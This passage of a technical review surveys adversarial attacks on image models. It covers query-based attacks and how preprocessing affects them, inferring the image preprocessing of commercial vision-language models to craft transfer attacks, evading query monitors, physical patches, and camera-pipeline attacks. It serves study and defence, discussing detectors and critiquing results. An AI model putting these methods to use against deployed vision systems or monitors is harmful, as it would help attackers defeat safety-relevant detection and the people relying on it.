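For example, suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the model makes a mistake when 2a + b exceeds some threshold. The best direction is about 27 degrees from the a axis. Four probes, one in each direction along each axis, give an estimate of 45 degrees. Four more along the diagonals improve it to 22.5 degrees.

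An image with 150,528 values has so many dimensions that a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. Its cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.002, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averaging 100 random probes raises the cosine to only about 0.02, even when the boundary is nearly flat. The attacker makes up for this by repeating the process over many rounds. In each round, they take a step along the estimated direction g, shorten it if the model's answer becomes correct again, and then blend the result with the original to return to the boundary. This gradually brings the misclassified image closer to the original.

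Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 network with 100 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the median Euclidean norm of the perturbation, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The figure in brackets is the equivalent root-mean-square change per value, in grey levels out of 255.

| Queries per image | To cause any error | To cause a chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 (6.4) | 71.99 (47) |
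| 5,000 | 2.30 (1.5) | 38.79 (25) |
| 20,000 | 0.84 (0.6) | 10.95 (7) |

An untargeted attacker can find a faint perturbation with a few thousand queries, while a targeted attacker needs many more. These query counts apply to a network that receives exactly the values the attacker sends.

### How preprocessing wastes queries and perturbation

Sitawarin and colleagues tested gradient-free attacks on systems that preprocess images before the model sees them. Preprocessing often maps neighbouring images to the same model input, and the attacker learns nothing new from a probe that gives the model the same input as the starting image.

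Rounding to 8 bits is enough to cause this problem. HopSkipJump sets the length of a probe to the current distance from the original divided by the number of values. At a distance of 10, this changes a typical value by about 0.00004 grey levels, so rounding leaves nearly every value unchanged. HopSkipJump also subtracts the average answer from each answer to reduce noise, so the estimate is zero if all the probes in a batch return the same answer.

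Without preprocessing, the attack's perturbations that caused errors in a ResNet-18 network had an average norm of 3.6. With rounding to 8 bits, the average norm was 29.1 at the attack's default settings and 5.0 after the researchers tuned them. Each attack used 5,000 queries per image.

Nearest-neighbour resizing mainly makes the attacker waste perturbation on pixels it ignores. The model's answers contain no information about these pixels, so the attacker changes them at random. Blending with the original image shrinks every change by the same proportion, so it doesn't selectively remove the useless ones.

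The perturbation therefore stays spread across the full image, and its norm has to grow by the ratio of the widths. Multiplying 3.6 by that ratio gives 16.5 for images 1,024 pixels wide, 8.2 for 512 and 4.1 for 256, close to the measured 16.5, 8.1 and 3.9.

The next table compares untargeted HopSkipJump with attacks that account for the preprocessing. Images are resized from 1,024 to 224 pixels, and the numbers in brackets are again the root-mean-square change in grey levels.

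| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 (2.4) | – |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 (2.4) | 3.7 (0.5) |
| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 (3.7) | 6.0 (0.9) |
| Bicubic resizing | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.5 (0.6) |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 (6.4) | 3.1 (2.0) |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 (6.0) | 1.5 (1.0) |

An attacker who ignores nearest-neighbour resizing needs 4.6 times the norm, but the typical change per value is still 2.4 grey levels, the same as without resizing, because the perturbation is spread over more pixels. It is therefore unclear whether a person would notice the larger perturbation more easily. Rounding and JPEG do not change the image's size, so the larger norms in those rows also mean larger changes to each value.

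### Two attacks that account for preprocessing

Sitawarin and colleagues' first method, the bypassing attack, avoids the preprocessing during the search. The attacker shrinks the image to the model's input size on their own computer and attacks the small version. This version is already the right size, so the service's resizing doesn't change it and each probe reaches the model intact. The attacker then uses the pseudo-inverse described earlier to transfer the result to the full-size original or, for a crop, puts the original border back.

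The bypassing attack minimises the change to the small image, which doesn't always minimise the change to the large one. When bilinear resizing reduced the width only slightly, from 256 to 224 pixels, the attack's changes had an average norm of 6.1, compared with 5.1 for an attacker who ignored the resizing.

Rounding and JPEG need another method because they allow only certain output values, so a search that moves in small steps keeps landing on the same image. In the biased-gradient attack, the attacker applies the preprocessing to each probe before sending it and calculates how far, and in which direction, the result really moved:

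u′_b = (t(x + αu_b) − t(x)) / ‖t(x + αu_b) − t(x)‖

Here t is the preprocessing and α is the size of the random change. The attacker replaces u_b with u′_b in the estimate to concentrate it on directions that survive preprocessing. The attacker then uses the chain rule, with a differentiable approximation of t, to convert the estimate into a change to the original image.

With JPEG at quality 60, this attack needed a smaller perturbation than the ordinary attack needed without compression. This may be because JPEG's rounding enlarges some small changes, which an attacker who knows about the compression can exploit.

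Even an attack that accounted for the preprocessing needed tuning. With its default settings, the biased-gradient attack on JPEG at quality 60 needed a norm of 22.2, worse than the 9.2 of a well-tuned attack that ignored compression. The researchers tried several settings for each attack and reported the best one. A real attacker would need extra queries to find that setting but could then reuse it for many images.

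### Identifying the preprocessing by guess and check

Both methods require the attacker to know t. Sitawarin and colleagues showed how to identify it from labels alone, starting with two images that the service labels differently. The attacker repeatedly halves the difference between them until they differ by one grey level in a single value but still receive different labels. This takes about 40 queries. The pair is unstable because almost any larger disturbance that reaches the model gives both images the same label.

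The attacker then guesses the preprocessing and makes changes to both images that this preprocessing would erase. For example, if they guess that the service crops images from 256 to 224 pixels, they change only the outer border. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before and both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, some of the change reaches the model, and at least one label will probably change. The attacker repeats the test until the chance of accepting a wrong guess is at most 1%.

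The researchers tried this on ten randomly chosen image classifiers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Most models there come with a description of their preprocessing, so the researchers could check the answers.

| Preprocessing to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing with a typical size and method | 49 |
| Any central crop | 52 |
| JPEG at any quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |
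| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

"Typical" means at least two models used the same settings. Crops are quick to identify because each answer rules out about half of the remaining sizes, whereas for an arbitrary resize the attacker has to test the possibilities one by one. Even 632 queries are only about an eighth of the 5,000 used to attack one image. Sitawarin and colleagues note that the attacker has to identify the preprocessing only once for each system.

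The method can identify only preprocessing that is on the attacker's list of guesses. Unusual or secret preprocessing would be harder to identify, but many developers use standard libraries and common sizes.

### Several steps in a row

When a service applies several preprocessing steps, the attacker can identify them one at a time by treating the later steps as part of the model. Having several steps still makes the attack itself much less effective, as Sitawarin and colleagues found with QEBA, a targeted label-only attack that chooses its probes from coarser patterns than HopSkipJump does.

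Without preprocessing, QEBA needed an average perturbation norm of 19.1. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels, the norm rose to 90.5 when the attack ignored the resizing. Accounting for that single step reduced the norm to 19.4, which removed nearly all of the increase.

The researchers then resized images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and rounded them to 8 bits. The norm was 122.4 for an attacker who ignored these steps and 97.9 for one who accounted for them. When JPEG compression at quality 60 replaced the rounding, the norms were 283.1 and 153.7. A norm of 153.7 corresponds to a typical change of about 22 grey levels per value, which would be hard to hide. Services ordinarily resize, crop and compress uploaded photographs, so the results for single steps probably make label-only attacks look more practical than they are.

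### Inferring how commercial models handle images

*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to infer how vision-language models process images from their text answers. Most such models divide an image into square patches and turn each patch into a token, the unit of data the model processes. The researchers showed the models a six-by-six grid of coloured cells and asked for its size. If each cell is a whole number of patches wide, every border falls between two patches and each patch has a uniform colour. The model then loses the edges it would normally use to count the cells.

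The researchers varied the width of the cells and looked for regular drops in accuracy. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped at multiples of 14 pixels, which implies patches 14 pixels wide, and GPT-4.1-mini's dropped at multiples of 16.

GPT-4o showed no regular pattern, which suggested that the service resizes every image to a fixed size first. The researchers therefore placed the grid in the corner of a larger blank canvas. If the canvas is L pixels wide, the service resizes it to S pixels, and the patches are P pixels wide, accuracy should drop whenever the cell width is a multiple of

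T = PL/S

With a 448-pixel canvas, the drops came at multiples of 14, so S had to be 32 times P. Several combinations fit, such as S = 448 with P = 14, or S = 512 with P = 16. To choose between them, the researchers resized the images to each candidate size themselves and checked which size kept the model's answers most consistent with its answers for the original images. A width of 512 pixels was clearly the best match, which implies 16-pixel patches.

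The researchers could confirm their method directly on open models such as Qwen3-VL, but for commercial models their only evidence was that the results were consistent. They also assumed that the service does not crop images. The full procedure took about 48,000 queries for one configuration, but a version with about 8,000 already showed the pattern and would cost roughly $10 to $50.

Hu and colleagues then used this knowledge in a transfer attack with three surrogate models and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They adjusted each image to fool the surrogates after one commercial model's preprocessing but not after the other's. They tested 1,000 images and counted an attack as successful if the commercial model named the wrong category they had chosen.

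| Images aimed at | Success against GPT-4o | Success against Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model in particular | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

In this experiment, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew the target model's preprocessing, by 8 percentage points against GPT-4o and 5 against Claude 3.7. Images aimed at Claude still worked more than three times as often on GPT-4o, although the paper describes them as reversing which model is more vulnerable. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from something other than preprocessing, perhaps how closely each resembles the surrogates.

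### Compression, detection and visibility

An attacker who has found an adversarial example with queries may still need it to survive compression, evade an automatic detector and look normal to people. *How stealthy is stealthy?* introduced ECLIPSE and compared it with three other score-based attacks on all three requirements. ECLIPSE blurs its estimate of the gradient and uses a surrogate to decide which parts of the image to alter. The blurring produces coarser changes, which JPEG preserves better.

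Every attack tried to make a classifier label cats as dogs. The researchers counted how many of the altered images lost less than 0.05 of the "dog" score under JPEG compression. They also trained a detector on the images' frequencies and asked 127 people to rate how visible the alterations were.

| Attack | Kept its score after JPEG | Detector's performance (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
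|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

ECLIPSE has the best balance, but its success rate under compression is lower than the 89% given in the paper's conclusion. That figure is the share of images whose score fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" exceeds 0.5, so an image could lose almost 0.3 and end up near 0.2, which may be too low to fool the classifier.

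The three tests also used different images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation limit was 0.1 for compression and detection but 0.05 for the survey. The results therefore do not show that any single image met all three requirements. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per image, which gives the service many chances to detect the attack.

### Query limits and monitoring

Limiting how fast customers can send queries provides little protection. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, enough to send 20,000 queries in about 11 minutes. Limiting the total number of queries would be more effective. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, about half of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries or none, but a public service that processes photographs for paying customers could hardly set such a low limit.

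Such a service can instead look for the many slightly different versions of one picture that a query attack sends. The detector Blacklight compares pieces of each new image with pieces of earlier ones. However, similar images can be innocent, as when a security camera films the same street all day.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check. Once the detector has found a group of similar images, it tests whether the model's confidence scores are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. The researchers expected no such trend in ordinary camera images.

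The researchers tested the new detector on a stream of 5,000 unrelated photographs, 2,000 camera images and the first 50 queries from each of 20 attack runs, and repeated the test for five kinds of attack. On ImageNet, Blacklight's default settings caught 91% of the attack queries but had a false-positive rate of 42%. When tuned for maximum accuracy, Blacklight had no false positives but caught only 54% of the attack queries. The new detector caught almost all of them with a false-positive rate of 6%, and needed an average of 45 queries to recognise an attack.

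This is far fewer than the thousands of queries that HopSkipJump needs for a faint perturbation, but about as many as it takes to identify a typical resizing method. An attacker might therefore learn the preprocessing before triggering an alarm but would struggle to finish the attack.

False alarms remain a problem for large services. If 6% of ordinary images triggered an alarm, a service that receives a million a day would have 60,000 false alarms to deal with. The rate could be lower for services that receive fewer near-identical images than the test stream contained. The researchers also shuffled the camera images, which removes trends between successive frames. However, the detector raised no false alarms in a separate test on 100 sequences of successive frames.

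Attackers can adapt to monitoring too, by making their queries look less alike or by spreading them over several accounts, which defeats detectors that examine each account separately. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the Blacklight detector caught at least 95% of runs by competing label-only attacks but none by an attack adapted to avoid it. Lee and colleagues found their own detector robust against one adaptive method, but others might still evade it.

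Services can also make their answers less useful to attackers. Hiding the confidence scores forces attackers to use label-only methods, which generally need more queries. Sitawarin and colleagues cite studies in which adding a little random noise to each input impeded the label-only attacks of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest randomising the preprocessing so that attackers cannot identify it.

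None of this stops an attacker who prepares the image elsewhere. A transfer attack may reach the service as a single picture, with no earlier queries to compare it with. An attacker who has the same phone app or camera can also send unlimited queries to their own copy, and if it runs offline, the provider never sees those queries.

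## Changing the scene in front of the camera

An attacker who can change only the scene might print a pattern and place it in the camera's view, but the printer, air, lens, sensor and image signal processor (ISP) all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. Researchers disagreed at first about whether adversarial examples could reliably survive these changes. Their survival depends largely on whether the attacker accounts for the changes when designing the pattern.

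### What capture does to a printed pattern

Printers can produce fewer colours than screens, and they reproduce many colours inaccurately. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) describes printing errors as the main obstacle in its experiments with a colour laser printer.

Distance removes fine detail. Suppose an object 1 m wide spans 1,000 pixels at 1 m from the camera. A stop sign 75 cm wide then spans 150 pixels at 5 m and 30 pixels at 25 m. Stripes 1 cm wide on the sign cover 2 pixels each at 5 m, but at 25 m each pixel averages two and a half stripes, and the pattern fades towards a uniform tone. Viewing the sign from an angle also removes detail, but only in one direction. At 60 degrees from straight on, the sign appears half as wide.

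In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues describe two sources of blur inside the camera. A filter in front of the sensor spreads the light slightly to prevent aliasing, and each sensor element averages the light that falls on it. Poor focus and movement add more blur. Colour detail is reduced further because the ISP estimates two of the three colours at every pixel. Sensor noise can hide a faint pattern, and the ISP's denoising and JPEG compression may then remove the pattern along with the noise.

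Lighting, haze, white balance and tone mapping mostly shift the whole image and leave fine detail in place. Haze, for example, mixes the light from an object with light from the sky:

seen = e^(−βd) · I + (1 − e^(−βd)) · S

Here I is the object's brightness, S is the sky's, d is the distance and β measures how much light the air scatters. If β is 0.01 per metre, two stripes that differ by 100 grey levels up close differ by 67 at 40 m, whether they are wide or narrow. Tone mapping changes contrast unevenly, so the same perturbation is weaker on a bright surface than on a dark one. With a typical gamma curve of p^(1/2.2), raising a dark value from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the output by about 0.022, but raising a bright one from 0.80 to 0.81 raises it by only 0.005.

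### The first photographs of printed attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary digital attacks still work when the image reaches the classifier through a camera. They printed ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the Inception v3 classifier, whose weights they knew. Codes in the corners of each page allowed software to straighten the photograph and cut out each picture at its original size. The researchers took the photographs in normal indoor lighting, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page.

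They used three attacks: the one-step gradient method, an iterated version, and an iterated version that aimed for the label to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the classifier labels correctly again after a camera captures them. Each test started with 102 randomly chosen pictures.

| Attack | Destroyed at a limit of 2/255 | Destroyed at a limit of 16/255 |
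|---|---|---|
| One step | 61.1% | 12.5% |
| Iterated | 71.7% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, least likely label | 82.1% | 72.2% |

At the larger limit, the classifier correctly classified 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered pictures and 36.4% of the photographs of pictures altered by the one-step attack. The iterated attacks were stronger when the classifier received the image files directly, but they lost more of their effect when the images were printed and photographed. They later proved more fragile under JPEG compression too.

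An attacker who tests examples on a computer and prints only the most convincing ones may do worse than one who picks them at random. Kurakin and colleagues selected iteratively generated examples that the classifier got wrong with at least 80% confidence. Once photographed, 60.0% of these no longer fooled the classifier, compared with 40.4% of randomly chosen ones. They suggest that such high confidence depends on delicate combinations of pixel values that are lost in a photograph.

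They also applied simple digital changes to 1,000 pictures. Changing the brightness or contrast, which shifts the whole image, destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples from the first two attacks and fewer than 20% from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine detail, destroyed more, up to 80–90% of the iterated examples.

The attack did not account for the camera, so a better-prepared attacker could achieve at least these rates. But the setting was easy for the attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the prints seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, with only small changes in distance, angle and light.

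### The dispute over stop signs

As a car moves, its distance and angle to a sign keep changing. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this would defeat existing attacks. They used YOLO, a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds in a picture. They altered photographs of stop signs by up to 51 grey levels per pixel, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

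At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterated attack. At 1.5 m, it detected 28% and 27%, but it was already missing most of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left little room for an attack to show any effect.

Another experiment tested YOLO on patterns computed on a separate traffic-sign classifier. With the one-step attack, the detection rate at 0.5 m was 47%, compared with 67% for unaltered signs. At 1.5 m it was 7%, compared with 30%. The one-step pattern worked better from farther away, probably because it was coarser. The experiment showed that a pattern works best at a particular scale, which need not correspond to a short distance.

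Lu and colleagues also fixed altered, printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely missed the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and was right in all the others, so a majority vote over successive frames would have corrected the error. The researchers acknowledged that their attack was not ideal, because it tried to change all of YOLO's outputs instead of just the score for stop signs. Their experiment with viewing angles was also small. They left open whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions.

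Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered this the same month in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), with a method that optimises a pattern over many views at once. Another 2017 attack, RP2, targeted road signs and had high success rates in drive-by tests, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Lu's group obtained data from RP2's designers and replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). By December the group had changed its position and reported working attacks of its own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017).

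### Optimising over many views

The method of Athalye and colleagues is called expectation over transformation. Let x be the original pattern, x′ the attacker's version and y* the label the attacker wants. Each t is one way in which the pattern might reach the model, with its own angle, distance, lighting and noise, and T is the distribution of these possibilities. The attacker chooses x′ to maximise

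E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

E is the average over T. The first term rewards a high probability of the chosen label. The second penalises visible differences, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived colour differences. λ sets the balance between the two terms. At each step the attacker draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results.

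Suppose part of a stop sign is a strip of four printed squares. At 5 m the camera records one pixel per square. At 10 m each pixel averages two neighbouring squares, and at 20 m a single pixel averages all four. The software resizes the strip to four pixels before classifying it. The classifier reports a stop sign if its score is positive, and the score is 30 without an attack. Brightening the first or third pixel by one level lowers the score by 3, while brightening the second or fourth raises it by 1. The attacker can brighten or darken each square by at most 10 levels.

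An attacker who considers only the view from 5 m brightens the first and third squares and darkens the other two. This lowers the score by 80. From farther away, the bright and dark squares average out, so the attack has no effect.

The gradient is different at 10 m and 20 m, where brightening any one square by one level lowers the score by 1. Averaged over the three distances, each level of brightening lowers the score by 5/3 for the first or third square and by 1/3 for the second or fourth, so the attacker brightens all four.

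| Distance | Score with the pattern for 5 m | Score with the pattern for all three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | −50 | −10 |
| 10 m | 30 | −10 |
| 20 m | 30 | −10 |

The second pattern is weaker at 5 m but causes an error from every distance. Its average score is −10, compared with about 3 for the first.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes of scale from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and changes in brightness. Inception v3 gave the attacker's randomly chosen label in 96.4% of the transformed views. For solid objects, they optimised the surface colours and treated rendering the object from each viewpoint as the transformation. For a fixed viewpoint, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so its gradient is easy to compute. The average success rate across 200 simulated objects was 83.4%.

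The researchers then made a turtle and a baseball with a colour 3D printer and photographed each one 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and as a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. It had recognised unaltered versions of both objects every time. The printer's colours were inaccurate, so the researchers included random colour errors among the transformations.

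This disproved the general idea that a changing viewpoint protects a model, but it did not establish whether it protects one in a car approaching a sign. The farthest simulated camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas a car's distance from a sign can shrink tenfold. Covering a wider range of transformations also generally requires a larger perturbation, and the method gives no guarantee for views outside that range.

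### Designing for long distances

Making the random transformations stronger does not make a printed pattern work better across distances. Cheng and colleagues tried to hide people from the YOLOv5 detector with a printed sheet of 72 by 50 cm, held in front of the body. They photographed people at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m and measured the share the detector missed. Sheets made with an earlier method, designed for T-shirts, averaged 22%. Tripling the random variation in colour and noise during design lowered the average to 10%, and using ten times the variation lowered it to 8%.

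Simulating the effects of distance more accurately when designing the attack pattern raised the average success rate from 22% to 65%. The simulation modelled haze, lens blur, sensor averaging and the camera's colour adjustments. It had only 15 adjustable values, which were fitted to photographs of 45 printed pictures taken at seven distances.

Near and far views still required different coarse patterns. Coarse detail is visible at both distances, but fine detail only up close. The researchers therefore optimised the coarse detail mainly for long distances and the fine detail for short ones, which raised the average to 74%. The same sheet achieved 68% and 72% with two other phones. The attacker did not need the exact detector either, since a pattern designed on two versions of another detector, Mask R-CNN, averaged at least 75% on five detectors not used in its design.

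### Why visible patches became the usual attack

A perturbation of 4 grey levels is easily lost among printing errors, haze and noise. It also has to cover most of the image to have much effect, and an attacker in the street cannot repaint the background but can change one surface as much as they like. In a linear model whose weights are equal in size, the greatest possible shift in the score depends on the total size of the changes, so changing 5% of the pixels by 100 levels can shift the score more than changing every pixel by 4.

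In 2016, researchers attacked face-recognition systems with patterned spectacle frames, which covered few pixels but changed them strongly. Tom Brown and others later used expectation over transformation to design a patch that works in many different scenes, so an attacker can print it once without knowing what else will be in the picture.

Attacks that use clothing must also work while the wearer moves. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) simulated creases in the cloth when designing a patch that hides a person from a detector. Its success rate was up to 82.28% in digital tests against the YOLOv7 detector and 65% in physical tests against a smaller detector in smart cameras. Because the tests used different detectors, the gap between these rates does not measure the effect of camera capture alone. *UV-Attack* (2025) models the moving body in three dimensions. It reports a 92.7% success rate against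 the FastRCNN detector in video of people in varied poses, compared with 28.5% for an earlier camouflage method. Without access to the target model, it reached 49.5% against YOLOv8.

People and software can notice a strange pattern, which is a drawback for the attacker in some settings. A guard may stop someone in a conspicuous shirt, but an unattended camera that records only detected people might store no footage for anyone to review.

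### Small perturbations that survive printing

Xu and colleagues challenged the assumption that a physical attack has to be visible. They printed the altered picture and photographed it rather than simulating the capture. They then computed the gradient from the photograph and applied it to the digital file, using the same straight-through method that attackers use against JPEG. They made a new print for each step.

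When the attack was designed to account for photographic capture, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 12 steps, a ResNet-50 classifier got none of the six photographed pictures right. When the design ignored capture, the classifier got three right at the same limit and two at 16/255.

The accuracy of zero is weak evidence, because the test used only six pictures and the classifier got one of them wrong without any attack. Getting none of the other five right is compatible with a true accuracy as high as 45%. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew the classifier's weights and could photograph every trial version with the target camera. Software used markers on the page to straighten each photograph and cut out the pictures, much as in the 2016 experiment. The photographs varied slightly because the phone was handheld, but the researchers did not test other distances, other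 cameras or steep angles.

The researchers tested small perturbations to patches only in CARLA, a driving simulator. The patches were flat screens in 20 street scenes, and the researchers tried to disrupt a detector of vehicles and pedestrians. They measured AP50, an average precision score that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.

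| Limit on the change to the patch | Simulator's own images used in the design | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 43.29% |
| 2/255 | Yes | 33.20% |
| 4/255 | Yes | 17.12% |
| 8/255 | Yes | 4.22% |
| None | No | 38.73% |
| None | Yes | 0.00% |

An attacker who used the simulator's own images did more damage with a change of 2 grey levels than an attacker who ignored those images did with an unlimited change. Accurate knowledge of how images are captured therefore mattered more than the size of the perturbation. But the test used no printer or real camera, so the 4.22% result does not show that a faint printed patch would work on a street.

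These results suggest that capture removes only the small perturbations that the attacker has not fitted to the capture process. The most plausible target is a fixed camera that always views the same surface, if the attacker can get its pictures or copy its set-up. Against a moving car, the pattern would have to work over many views, which usually requires a larger change. Xu and colleagues leave combining their method with expectation over transformation to future work.

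### The ISP and the lens as part of the target

Two cameras can run the same model but give it different pictures of the same scene. *All You Need is RAW* (2021), which proposes camera processing as a defence, notes that hardware image signal processors (ISPs) are proprietary, that users do not know how they behave, and that their steps have no usable gradients. An attacker can still train a neural network to imitate an ISP from examples of its input and output, then compute gradients through that network.

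Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, used this idea to fool one camera while sparing others with the same classifier. If f is the target's ISP followed by the classifier, and each fᵢ is the same classifier behind another ISP, the attacker minimises

L(f(x + δ), y*) + Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

The first term pushes the target camera's output towards the chosen label, y*, and the others keep the remaining cameras' outputs close to what they were. A general model of the ISP was not accurate enough for this, so the researchers refined it on altered versions of the images they wanted to attack.

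The tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, two hardware image signal processors (ISPs) and two simple software ones. The attack produced the chosen label in 92.2% of attempts against the Movidius Myriad 2 and 93.8% against the ARM Mali C71. Images designed for the ARM chip also fooled the Movidius chip 34.3% of the time, but only 4.8% of the time when the attack included terms to avoid fooling the other cameras. Whether a perturbation causes an error can therefore depend on the ISP.

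The researchers photographed pictures on a monitor, then added the perturbation digitally to the raw image before the ISP processed it, so they did not alter the scene itself. A real attacker would need access to the connection between the sensor and the ISP.

Their lens experiment did use a real camera. They altered the pictures on the monitor by up to 8% of the brightness range, or about 20 grey levels, and photographed them through one of two lenses. Attacks succeeded 90.7% of the time when they targeted a commercial Fujinon lens and 91.5% when they targeted a simpler three-element lens, but only about 5% of the time through the lens they did not target. Each lens blurs fine patterns differently, and the perturbations appeared to exploit this. The camera stood on a tripod, centred on the screen, so the result provides little evidence of how the attack would work on a moving object or without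 knowing which lens is in use.

An attacker who does not know which camera a system uses needs a pattern that works on any camera. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues used two conventional cameras and four phones to photograph people holding patches, taking 20 pictures of each patch with each device. An older patch hid the person from YOLOv5 in 35% of pictures from the Canon camera but in none from the iPhone. The detector's performance on people without patches hardly changed between cameras.

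Wei and colleagues then designed a patch P against an imitation ISP with six adjustable settings, Θ, which control colour, tone and denoising:

max over P, min over Θ, of L

L is the detector's loss. The optimization alternates between improving the patch and finding the image signal processor (ISP) settings that weaken it most. Expectation over transformation would instead average over random settings.

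| Method of designing the patch | Range across six cameras | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No ISP | 55–85% | 70.0% |
| Random ISP settings | 50–80% | 68.3% |
| Most damaging ISP settings | 90–100% | 95.8% |

Random ISP settings worked no better than leaving out the ISP, much as stronger random noise did not help Cheng and colleagues at long distances. The advantage came from focusing on the settings that made the patch fail. With only 20 pictures per camera, the differences between individual cameras are uncertain, but the gap between the averages is large.

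JPEG compression barely weakened the best patch, which still succeeded 93.3% of the time. Training the detector on such patches reduced the patch's success rate to zero, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. These tests used patches designed for the original detector, so an attacker who designed a new one for the retrained detector might succeed more often.

### Adding false traces of a camera

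Some detectors look for signs that AI generated or altered a picture. To evade them, a forger may want to make such a picture look as if it came from a camera. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this by simulating a camera's sensor and image signal processor (ISP). It first weakens traces of the image generator. A neural network then estimates a raw sensor image that could have produced the picture. The program adds noise to this raw image and passes it through the simulated ISP, which spreads the noise across neighbouring pixels and colours.

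The noise combines a part whose variance grows with brightness, like the random arrival of light at a real sensor, and a part whose variance is constant, like electronic noise. The attack requires no gradients or queries and processed 1,000 pictures in 32 seconds. On 8,000 pictures from eight image generators, the average success rate ranged from 59.10% to 86.59% across four detectors.

Adding noise without the simulated ISP fooled SAFE, one of these detectors, 62.73% of the time, and including the ISP raised this to 81.54%. But SAFE also failed on 38.37% of pictures when the program only weakened the generator's traces, a step that changed pixel values by about half a grey level on average. The attack therefore contributes less than its success rate suggests.

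The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that the attack succeeds because its noise resembles a real camera's. The paper presents brightness-dependent noise as the key difference between photographs and AI-generated pictures. Yet against SAFE, constant noise alone succeeded 80.61% of the time, almost as often as both kinds together, while brightness-dependent noise alone succeeded only 46.29% of the time. SAFE may be sensitive to processed noise whether or not it resembles a real sensor's. The experiments used no real camera, and the forger alters the image file.

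## Interfering with the lens, the sensor or the camera's signal

An attacker can shine light on an object instead of printing a pattern on it, put something in front of the lens, send light into the camera from the side, or disturb the electrical signal that leaves the sensor. These methods let the attacker control only a few quantities, such as the position and colour of a blurred dot or the strength of a laser, rather than individual pixels.

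### Optimising a few settings instead of pixels

Instead of a perturbation δ, the attacker searches for a list of settings, θ, and uses a function π to simulate how those settings change the picture x. They try to maximise

E[ L(f(π(x; θ)), y) ]

where L, f and y are the loss, the model and the correct label, as before. As in expectation over transformation, E is an average, here over many pictures of the object and often many viewpoints and lighting conditions. If π is differentiable, the attacker can use the chain rule to find how each setting affects the loss. Otherwise they can try different settings and keep the ones that work best.

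An attacker with fewer settings to adjust usually needs a larger disturbance. The four-pixel classifier described earlier computes 2a − b + c − 3d, and its score for the unaltered picture is 0.2. An attacker who controls every pixel can make the score negative by changing each one by 0.03. If they instead have a lamp that brightens c and d equally, each 0.01 of extra brightness lowers the score by 0.02, so they have to add more than 0.1. If the lamp can reach only a and b, extra light raises the score, and the attack fails at any brightness.

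### Infrared light on traffic signs

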